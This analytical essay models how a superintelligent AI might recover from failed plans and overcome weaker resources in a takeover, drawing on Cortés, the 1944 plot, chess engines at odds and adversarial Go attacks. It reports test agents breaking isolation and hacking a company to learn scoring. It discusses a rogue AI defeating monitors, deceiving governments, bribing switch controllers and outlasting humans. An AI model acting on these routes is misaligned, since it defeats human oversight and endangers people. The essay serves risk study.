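The adaptive-planner reply depends heavily on how often a failure would be fatal, and the figures given so far were only examples. We can't estimate this rate for an ASI from real campaigns, but they show what helps a planner recover. Hernán Cortés fled the Aztec capital in 1520 after losing hundreds of men, and captured it the next year. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 were defeated within a day and had no chance to try again. There is now also a short record of failed plans by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

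### Cortés loses a capital and takes it back

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had about 200,000 inhabitants. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about how an AI might take over, discusses the campaign in a 2020 post for AI Impacts as one of three precedents for a small force conquering a much larger one.

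Cortés's first plan was to rule the Aztec empire through its emperor, Moctezuma, whom he took hostage. In his letters to the king of Spain, he claimed that this had worked for months. Some historians doubt it, because Cortés told nobody about it at the time and contradicted himself about whether Moctezuma was a prisoner. They think he seized the emperor only in the spring of 1520, when he was already in trouble.

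Cortés's plan began to fail when the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés left some of his men in the Aztec capital, marched to the coast, defeated the new force in a surprise attack and persuaded the survivors to join him. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned to the capital, where the Aztecs besieged him and his men. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and each side blamed the other for his death.

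On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out along the causeways that joined the city to the shore. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from about 400 to 1,200, and at least a thousand of their native allies died with them.

The survivors reached Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and had joined Cortés the year before. The Aztecs were trying to unite the native kingdoms against the Spaniards. According to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995), a Tlaxcalan ruler named Maxixcatzin argued forcefully for staying loyal to Cortés, and his people agreed.

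Cortés then isolated the capital instead of trying to control it from inside, winning over or conquering the towns around it one at a time. He also acquired 13 boats so that he could fight on the lake that had trapped him the year before. By May 1521, according to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

The second plan also nearly failed. At the end of June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 others, roughly a tenth of the company, and executed the captives on top of the city's main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies then went home, according to the historian Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). They came back in July, when hunger, disease and fighting had forced the defenders into one district of the island. The city surrendered on 13 August, after what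 Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* calls a brutal siege of 75 days.

### How much was skill

Kokotajlo attributes Cortés's victory in Mexico to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country much better, would have conquered it if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and left. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, for example, and had learned which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate.

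The thought experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of cunning. Cortés also appeared to represent a distant empire that could send more ships, and Kokotajlo accepts that this may have been crucial in getting rulers to receive him. Five hundred local men with Spanish guns would have had no such empire behind them, and their neighbours might have had old reasons to distrust them.

Restall thinks the idea of an astonishing Spanish achievement began as the conquistadors' own publicity. Fewer than 1 percent of the people who attacked Tenochtitlan were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, members of the same broad language group as the Mexica, and many had been Aztec subjects until recently. According to HistoryNet, Restall's book on the conquest describes Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and survived a civil war among native peoples. According to a review in Not Even Past, the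 Tlaxcalans, not Cortés, chose the route to the capital in 1519, including a detour to Cholula. Historians had long puzzled over why the Spaniards massacred Cholula's lords, and Restall argues that the massacre was the Tlaxcalans' idea.

On this account, the coalition that wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan recovered from the defeat, and Cortés was a useful member of it, so it is a little misleading to say that he recovered. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), also thinks the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. Tlaxcala alone provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of Aztec tactics, food, and a safe place to retreat.

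But Spanish technology was probably one reason the allies chose Cortés. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. By his own account, Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, and on open ground a few horsemen could rout an enemy that had been winning. The Tlaxcalans already had one powerful enemy and couldn't easily fight another. Technology and allies were therefore not entirely separate causes.

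Cortés's skill is also hard to judge because so much of the evidence comes from him. A week after the flight from Tenochtitlan, he supposedly won a desperate battle at Otumba by leading a cavalry charge against the enemy commander. According to Origins, historians have suggested since at least 1958 that he invented the battle to please the king, and people at the time gave radically different accounts of it. His political skill is easier to believe in, because he kept enough allies to return with an enormous army.

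### How much was smallpox

Smallpox reached central Mexico in April or May 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. McCaa traces its slow spread inland, to Tlaxcala by September and to Tenochtitlan in September or October. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of only eighty days.

Historians disagree about how severe the epidemic was. Francis Brooks argued that it was a mild outbreak like those in Europe at the time, and that later writers had copied a Franciscan friar's exaggerated account. McCaa had some sympathy for this view at first but rejected it after comparing Spanish sources with others in Nahuatl, the Mexica's language. Nearly everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child, so healthy adults were always available to nurse the sick, but in Mexico whole households fell ill at once, and some people died of hunger because nobody could look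 after them. McCaa doesn't think anyone can calculate the death rate, but he places it well above the European level and below one half. One of Cortés's soldiers later testified that more than a quarter of the native population had died and that this had shortened the war.

The epidemic did political damage too. A new Mexica ruler normally established his authority by raiding the subject towns. The young Cuauhtémoc, who came to power when Cuitlahuac died, had no chance to do this, and Cortés was meanwhile winning those towns over. When the Spaniards returned to the city of Texcoco in January 1521, they met no opposition, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

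When a reader raised the subject of disease, Kokotajlo replied that it had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory. Disease killed Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin, as well as his enemies, and the Spaniards still had to fight their way into the city against a huge army.

The timing suggests both are partly right. Smallpox can't have saved Cortés on the night of 30 June, because it didn't reach Tenochtitlan until months later. He survived the summer because Tlaxcala took him in. But by the time he attacked again, the epidemic had killed his most successful opponent and many experienced soldiers, which probably made his second attempt easier. Cortés hadn't planned this; the governor of Cuba had accidentally caused the epidemic while trying to stop him.

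### What the conquest suggests about an AI

Kokotajlo says his examples are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI. He uses them to challenge the assumption that an AI starting with very little would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a way of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can begin with a small victory, use it to gain allies, and use the allies to win the next one. He pictures an AI takeover as a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers end up in charge.

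This model explains why Cortés could continue after losing so much. The Mexica killed hundreds of his men but couldn't reach the ally who would help him replace them. If Maxixcatzin had lost the argument in Tlaxcala, the flight from Tenochtitlan might have ended the expedition. Kokotajlo himself says the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times.

The model also depends on the allies misjudging what they are helping to build. According to Carballo, native states usually dominated and taxed the peoples they defeated without taking over their government or religion. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar from Spain, but came under an empire that wanted direct control. People who helped an AI defeat a rival might make a similar mistake. They would have had more warning, though, since people have been reading about treacherous machines for decades and the Tlaxcalans had no earlier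 Spanish conquest of Mexico to learn from.

Capturing the city did not give Spain secure control of Mexico either. Restall says only about a thousand Spaniards were present at the end of the siege, and two native states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were ready to dominate the region. The wars in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. In September 1521, an observer could reasonably have thought the Tlaxcalans had won. Native peoples lost power later and more gradually than the usual story suggests.

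A bigger problem is that Cortés is famous because he succeeded. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Origins describes a failure that the legend of Cortés may have encouraged. In 1603, during a Chinese uprising in Manila, the Spanish commander Luis Pérez Dasmariñas told his men that 25 soldiers were enough for all of China. He led them against a larger force on unfamiliar ground, and the rebels killed him.

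Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked cases to fit his argument. Within about 25 years of each other, Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque left the same small corner of Europe and defeated much larger opponents. Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso captured ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand men at a time, sometimes against enemies with more cannons, and without the help of an epidemic. Three such victories are unlikely to be pure luck, but they aren't three independent tests, since Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires. They support the claim that a small force can sometimes win, and even recover from a disaster, but they don't show how often it would.

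### The plot of 20 July 1944

Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and his fellow conspirators planned to kill Hitler and then take over Berlin using Operation Valkyrie, an existing plan for the reserve army to put down unrest. Troops would obey the Valkyrie orders without knowing they were helping a coup.

On 20 July 1944, Stauffenberg carried a bomb in his briefcase into a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He had had time to arm only one of his two explosive charges. After he left the room, another officer apparently moved the briefcase behind a heavy table support, which shielded Hitler from the blast. Four people died of their injuries, but Hitler survived.

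The conspirators had recovered from several failures before this. In March 1943, they smuggled a bomb onto Hitler's plane, and when it didn't explode, one of them retrieved the parcel before anyone discovered what was in it. A week later, an officer was ready to blow himself up beside Hitler at an exhibition, but Hitler left early and the officer defused the bomb. On 15 July 1944, conspirators in Berlin began issuing the Valkyrie orders, then learned that Stauffenberg had not set off his bomb. They pretended the orders had been an exercise. They could try again each time because nobody outside the group knew that anything had gone wrong.

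On 20 July, the conspirators in Berlin received conflicting reports about whether Hitler was alive, and they waited about three hours before issuing the main orders, partly because they had already used the excuse of an exercise and could hardly use it again. That evening, Major Otto Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government quarter for them, went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, who told him to crush the coup. Shortly after midnight, a firing squad shot Stauffenberg and three others in the courtyard of the army's headquarters in Berlin.

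In Paris, the conspirators' part of the plan worked almost perfectly. They arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police with little resistance, but had to release them once it was clear that Hitler was alive. Success in Paris couldn't make up for the failure in East Prussia, because the whole coup relied on soldiers who would stop cooperating if they learned that Hitler had survived.

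A better planner than Stauffenberg might have armed both charges, cut off Hitler's headquarters more thoroughly or chosen someone other than Remer. An ASI would be less likely to make such mistakes. But if its plan, like his, relied on people who would change sides as soon as they learned the truth, that weakness would be harder to fix.

Cortés and Stauffenberg were both known to their enemies after their first plans failed, but only Cortés had a refuge. The Mexica knew roughly where he had gone and failed to turn Tlaxcala against him, while Stauffenberg flew back to a city full of soldiers who obeyed Hitler. This suggests that an AI might survive even a very public failure if it had a refuge its opponents couldn't enter, but might otherwise survive only failures that nobody noticed.

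### AI agents that can try again

Current AI agents are far from superintelligent, but researchers can run them on the same task repeatedly and count how often they finish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed them in 6 of 10.

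If the true success rate is 30 percent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent. At 60 percent, it is 99 percent. But ten attempts are too few to be confident of either rate. By a standard calculation, 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

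The results suggest that long chains of steps are less of an obstacle than they might seem. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that completed the whole attack 30 percent of the time would have to get through each step about 96 percent of the time, and one that completed it 60 percent of the time would have to get through each step about 98 percent of the time. These per-step rates include steps the agent completed only after retrying within the same attempt, so it's unclear from the completion rates whether the agent made very few mistakes or recovered from many small ones.

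These tests also can't show how an agent would cope with an opponent who reacts, because the simulated network had no active defenders to notice the intrusion and try to stop it. The 83 percent figure assumes that the fifth attempt is as easy as the first. That is reasonable for a simulation that restarts each time, but a real company that had caught four intrusions would have changed its passwords and called in help.

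The research organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time. For an 80 percent success rate, the length fell to 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but the gap shows how much less capable an agent can seem when it has to be reliable.

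The more relevant figure depends on whether the agent can try again. If it could fail safely, an agent with three independent tries might succeed more than 80 percent of the time on tasks of nearly five hours. If a single failure would expose it, the 27-minute figure is more relevant, and even an 80 percent success rate might be much too low.

But repeated tries can all fail for the same reason, just as backup plans can. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, retrying a failed task doesn't help unless the agent changes its approach.

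### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so the attack wasn't a takeover attempt.

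The agents exchanged enough messages that hundreds of them could have learned from one agent's failure, but the number of messages doesn't show how often they did, or whether they changed course when something went wrong. The timeline shows more about how the defenders responded. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them.

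The other incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent submitted malicious code to a human maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a piece of software, and the maintainer rejected it. This was a much simpler defence than tracking down hundreds of agents, because the maintainer only had to recognise that the code shouldn't go in, and didn't need to know the agent's plan or be a better programmer. The rejection doesn't show whether the agent would have given up, improved the code or looked for a less careful maintainer.

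OpenAI could contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them, because they were running in its own test. An ASI that had copied itself elsewhere might be harder to stop. But governments and companies that knew they were fighting for control of the future would presumably search much harder than anyone did in July. Neither incident involved a superintelligence or people who had organised in advance to resist one, so it is unclear from them which difference would matter more.

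## How far skill can make up for a weaker starting position

Lee objected that a rogue AI, unlike a chess player, wouldn't start with equal resources. Cortés overcame a disadvantage of that kind, but nobody can rerun his campaign with fewer men to see when it would have failed. Chess players can test something similar, because a strong player facing a much weaker one can give material odds, which means starting without one or more pieces. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger player starts without a queen.

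### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023, an amateur chess player rated roughly 1,100 took different pieces away from the chess engine Stockfish 14 and played a series of games against it at each handicap. Stockfish 14's rating is estimated at about 3,550, so the Elo formula would give the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | The amateur's results |
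|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Lost about 20 games before the first draw, then needed about 30 more for the first win |
| Knight | Lost every game |

At queen odds, the amateur played safely and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full army is worth 39 points, excluding the king. Stockfish, without its queen, had 30. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18. The amateur would still lead by 9 points, but would have 1.5 times as much material as Stockfish instead of 1.3 times, and Stockfish would have few pieces left for setting traps.

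Starting without a rook handicapped Stockfish much less than starting without both bishops, although two bishops are nominally worth only one point more. A rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game. By the time the amateur's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of its material deficit.

The amateur concluded that the argument from skill also supports false predictions. Anyone could have used it, just as confidently, to argue that Stockfish was bound to beat an amateur while playing without its queen, but Stockfish lost nine times out of ten. On this view, a large enough disadvantage in resources always outweighs intelligence, and a rogue AI that people discovered early might face one that large. The amateur didn't claim to know what disadvantage would be equivalent to a missing queen for an AI in conflict with humanity.

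Extra material also helps only a player who can use it. As a child, the same amateur often lost to a much stronger father who played without his queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess programs, has estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident. If an ASI outmatched governments as much as a grandmaster outmatches an eight-year-old, the governments' armies and factories would protect us much less than their size suggests.

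### Programs that expect mistakes

The main objection to the experiment is that Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap. It looks for the move that works best against a perfect reply, which makes sense against an equal opponent. But a player who is a queen down will lose to perfect play, and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. Stockfish would reject a trap that a perfect opponent would see through, even if an amateur would fall into it nine times out of ten. One reader compared this to an AI that never asks a laboratory to make anything dangerous, because it assumes everyone there is as clever as it is and would understand what the request was for.

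Human grandmasters know better. At least two have climbed to high ratings online while deliberately giving up their queen early in every game.

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play at odds. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the method. The volunteers start with a strong neural network and train it on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which one side is missing a piece and the other side is a network that imitates human players. From these games, versions such as LeelaQueenOdds learn which positions lead people into mistakes.

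The volunteers also changed how Leela looks ahead. Programs like Leela explore possible moves and the opponent's replies, and they normally spend more and more of their effort on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. The longer they search, the closer their imagined opponent comes to playing perfectly. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this. The program explores the opponent's replies normally for the first *N* visits to a position and then freezes the proportions. If it examined a reply *n* times during those visits, it keeps choosing that reply with probability *n*/*N*, however good or bad the reply later proves to be.

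Suppose *N* is 10 and the program has examined an obvious capture six times, a retreat three times and a strange pawn move once. Deeper analysis then shows that only the pawn move saves the opponent. The usual search would concentrate on the pawn move and abandon the trap. Joshi's search keeps the pawn move's weight at 10 percent, roughly as if the opponent had one chance in ten of finding it.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

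| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, the program won less often when it examined 25 times as many positions. So greater planning ability can hurt the weaker side if it has the wrong picture of its opponent. An ASI could form a better picture by drawing on the great deal that people have written about their own mistakes.

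### How far the limit moved

In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz ratings at which humans would break even with Leela in games of five minutes per player, plus three seconds per move. Ratings on Lichess, a chess website, aren't interchangeable with those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Leela's missing piece | Lichess rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Queen | about 2550 |
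| Rook | about 3050 |
| Knight | about 3200 |

Magnus Carlsen's rating was 3131, so Kaufman expected even Carlsen to lose a match at knight odds. Kaufman thought that perhaps the top five blitz players in the world could win a match at rook odds.

In May 2025, The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that the chess engine Leela had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 at knight odds, meaning that Leela started each game without one of its knights. Only a year earlier, the grandmaster David Navara had beaten Leela 7–3 at the same odds (Sadler 2024, *GM David Navara*). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman 2025) reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, although he moved first in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the missing rook to make more difference.

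Leela can now hold its own against many strong players after giving up its queen for a single knight. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games at these odds. With three minutes per player, Leela scored more than 86 percent over about 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), grandmasters and other masters played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead. Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead 20–14.

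To break even in blitz against Leela at full queen odds, a human needs a FIDE rating of about 2350, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a discussion on a chess forum. If the Elo formula held for such games, someone rated 1100 could expect to score about one point in 1,300 games. The formula is unreliable over such a large gap, and the 2023 amateur wasn't playing under the same time limits. Even so, the extra queen that made the amateur a heavy favourite against Stockfish would be nowhere near enough against Leela.

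Today's AIs may be a poor guide to how large a lead would keep humanity safe. In 2023, Stockfish was already far better at chess than any human, but it did poorly when it started without its queen, mostly because nobody had designed it to play that way. Its results made it look as if skill could do little without material. Current AI agents aren't designed to take over the world from a weak position either.

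### More time to think

Most of these results come from very fast games, and short time limits help Leela a great deal. At queen odds, the FIDE rating a human needs to break even rises from 2350 to about 2550 when each player has one minute plus one extra second per move. Without the extra seconds, Nakamura may be the only person good enough to break even.

In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played strong players at a club in Jerusalem. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, with up to a dozen games running at once. In the games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which is the result expected of a player rated about 2320. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with Leela's blitz games at the same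 odds against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters, in which it performed at about 2910. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the humans.

From these results, Kaufman estimates that a human needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The second figure is less certain because Leela played only two games at knight odds in Jerusalem, winning both. If it is right, the world's best players, rated around 2800, should still beat Leela at knight odds in slow games, scoring about 76 percent.

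A player with a large material advantage may still have to play very accurately to beat a stronger opponent. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up against the chess engine Leela won with an accuracy score below 97 percent, measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

Prizes in Jerusalem gave people a reason to play seriously. Statistics from casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of such games, suggests that people who start winning often stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who lose find it interesting and keep trying. Many also copy Leela's quick pace even when they have plenty of time.

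Even a novice can beat Leela if the handicap is large enough. One reader of the analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, removed Leela's knights and bishops and won after about ten attempts. The reader thought that Leela had too few pieces left to create complications, so they could check each of its possible moves for threats. Humans might do something similar to a rogue AI by cutting it off from money, machines and people, even if they could never match its planning.

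So whether a smarter AI would win depends on how its advantage in skill compares with its disadvantage in everything else. But people who rely on that disadvantage need to be careful too. Kaufman recalls that ten years ago, in fast games, the best chess program was about level with an ordinary grandmaster when it started without a knight. The suggestion that a program might one day do the same without its queen would have seemed like a joke.

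### Hidden flaws in a stronger player

In the board game Go, a much weaker program has beaten a superhuman one without a handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the weaker program specifically to defeat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best humans.

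The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often falls only one move before KataGo loses the whole ring. The attacker is a poor player that human amateurs beat, even though KataGo beats professionals, so Go players can't be ranked on a single scale where the higher one always wins.

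More search doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues let KataGo search ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attackers had a lot of help. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and they trained against frozen copies that couldn't learn from losing. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo had. The flaw was hard to find without a method like this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it.

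Once the attacker had found the flaw, however, a human could use it without such access. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the trap to the program's training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further and brought its win rate back up to 92 percent. They then put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defence, beat the resulting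 program 81 percent of the time. They also built a program around a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained attacker.

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. A different attacker with more training still won 42 percent of games against a much deeper search. Stopping any one known attack was easy, but Tseng and colleagues always found another that worked, usually a variation on the same trap.

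An ASI might have flaws like this too. It could be better than us at almost everything and still have a blind spot that it doesn't know about and that a person could exploit. This is a good reason to doubt that higher average skill guarantees victory.

It is less clear that people could find the blind spot in time. Wang and colleagues' attacker learned by playing a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed. People couldn't fight thousands of practice wars against an ASI, and after a defeat the ASI would probably notice how it had lost and try to correct the mistake. Their best chance might be to test a captured copy, or one they had kept from before the AI escaped, and hope that any flaw they found would matter in a conflict.

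An ASI could use the same methods. If companies used a widely available AI model to monitor their systems, a rogue AI could get its own copy and look for inputs that the monitor misjudged. It could easily practise this in private, unlike a war. The monitor might then catch every attack that people had thought of and still miss one that the rogue AI had found through training.

### What the chessboard leaves out

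The handicaps in these games are small compared with what an AI might face. The piece-odds version of Leela gives up at most its queen and both rooks, which leaves it with 20 of its 39 points of material, or about half. An ASI with one data centre's worth of computing power would have far less than half of the world's resources. Results at queen odds can't show whether skill could make up for a disadvantage of a thousand to one.

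But a superintelligent AI could add to its resources in ways that Leela can't. Leela can't use the pieces it captures, and can strengthen its side only by promoting a pawn. An AI could earn money, rent computers and, like Cortés, find allies. Its starting position might therefore matter less than how quickly it could improve that position before people reacted.

A chess game also starts at a set time, whereas an ASI could choose its first move and when to make it. A clever player with few resources wouldn't normally start an open war while so far behind. Moving first also helps. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* surveys Leela's games and reports that, even without its queen, Leela does about 160 rating points better when it moves first. Humans could take the choice of move and timing away from an ASI only by discovering it before it was ready.

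The lack of turns might be an even greater advantage for the AI. In Jerusalem, the humans gained about 600 points because Leela had to wait while they thought. An ASI could take a thousand small actions while officials were still reading about the first, so the result of a slow game probably overstates humanity's chances unless people found a way to slow the AI down. Blocking its internet access, for example, might give them enough time.

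Other differences favour humanity. Leela can see every piece on the board, but an ASI would have to guess at things people had kept secret, such as a method of detecting it. It might reject a good plan because it wrongly expected a defence, or choose a plan that failed because of a defence it didn't know about.

An ASI might also have many opponents in a single conflict. When Leela plays a dozen games at once, losing one doesn't affect the others. But if one government found a way to track the ASI, it could tell the rest. The ASI might therefore need to deceive all of them, because a single investigator who was right could be enough to expose it. But many opponents can also obstruct one another, and the ASI might persuade some of them that the others were the real threat.

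People could also break the rules of the game. The simplest way to beat Leela would be to switch off Kaufman's computer, but players aren't allowed to do that. In a real conflict, people could try to switch off the ASI, though it could try to bribe whoever controls the switch.

### When the weaker side wins a war

Real wars avoid some of these problems, because they have no fixed rules or turns and both sides can gain allies. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that in wars since 1800 where one side was much stronger, the weaker side won about 30 percent of the time. Its share of wins rose from about 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent between 1950 and 1998.

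Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by the size of its armed forces and population, not by how well its leaders planned. By this measure, an ASI would probably be the weaker side in a conflict with humanity, at least at first. So these wars are no reason to think that humanity could beat a more intelligent enemy. If anything, they suggest that humanity might lose despite having more soldiers.

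Arreguín-Toft explains the results mainly by strategy. When both sides fought the same way, for example by meeting in open battle, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When the weaker side fought differently, for example by answering an invasion with guerrilla warfare, it won more than 60 percent of the time. An ASI would presumably also look for a kind of conflict in which humanity's tanks and factories mattered little.

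Still, an AI would probably win less often than these weaker sides did. Many of them, like North Vietnam against the United States, won by holding out until a distant enemy decided that the war was no longer worth fighting. Humanity couldn't withdraw in the same way, because it would be fighting where it lives, and an AI that only held out would survive without taking control. The count also leaves out weak countries that gave in without fighting, and these probably had the least chance of winning.

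If an ASI took over enough of the world's industry and weapons, humanity would become the materially weaker side. Guerrillas have won from that position, but they have usually depended on limits to what the stronger side would spend or do, and on its wanting something from the population it was trying to rule. An ASI that had no use for people might have neither weakness.

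## How long an AI would depend on things people control

An ASI would need people until machines could do all the work that keeps it running. AIs run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that data centres, power grids and water systems depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and technicians. If those people stopped working, the machines would eventually fail.

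This dependence gives people leverage. They could, for example, cut off the electricity to an AI's servers. And while an AI still needed human workers, it couldn't kill everyone without eventually destroying itself.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes the point at which people would lose this leverage. She calls AIs "self-sufficient" if they have factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them, so that they can keep growing in number without human labour. If a plague killed every human, self-sufficient AIs could repair their own equipment and keep their power stations running.

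An AI could survive getting rid of people before it was self-sufficient, as long as it became self-sufficient before its equipment failed. It could use the fuel and spare parts people left behind, and it would no longer have to share the electricity. If a tenth of its processors failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have 59 percent after five years and 12 percent after twenty. That might be enough time to build a chip plant. But if a power station shut down and no robot could restart it, the AI might have only hours. It could last alone only as long as its most urgent unmet need allowed. An AI that wasn't sure it could meet all its needs would have a good reason to keep people alive.

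People can use this leverage only if enough of them refuse to help. Suppose an AI needs one electricity supplier, and each of 20 companies has an 80 percent chance of turning it down. If they decide independently, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one agrees. Even if each has a 99 percent chance of refusing, the AI has an 18 percent chance of finding a supplier. To refuse, the companies also have to know that the customer is the AI. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs might fit into a fairly small space, possibly underground. That would hide the computers, but they would still use a lot of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat, which investigators could look for.

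### Which delays thinking can remove

How long an AI needed people would depend largely on how fast it could invent and build replacements for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be fast, because a superintelligent AI could save time by using existing data, simulations, over-engineering and ever faster laboratories. Kraus thinks some inventions might still be hard.

Suppose a research programme takes people ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for tests, deliveries and construction. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would do the thinking in about two days, but the programme would still take four years. Thinking a million times faster would save only two more days. To finish in a week, the AI would have to shorten the waiting by a factor of more than 200. The methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe are mostly ways to shorten it, so the dispute is about how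 much of the waiting an AI could avoid.

An AI could avoid some experiments. According to *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short online explainer, theory can partly replace experiment. Simulation helps unless the outcome depends on fine physical details that are unknown or would take too much computing power to model. In those cases, somebody has to make the measurement.

An AI could also run many experiments at once. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest combining tests, even if that makes the results hard to interpret, because the difficulty would matter less to something that thinks very fast. For example, suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemical designs works and that a test takes a week. Testing the designs one by one could take almost twenty years. But if the AI gives each design a different ten-digit binary number, it can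 prepare ten mixtures and test them all in the same week. The first mixture contains every design whose first digit is 1, the second contains every design whose second digit is 1, and so on. The AI can then identify the successful design, because its number has a 1 for each mixture that works and a 0 for each that doesn't.

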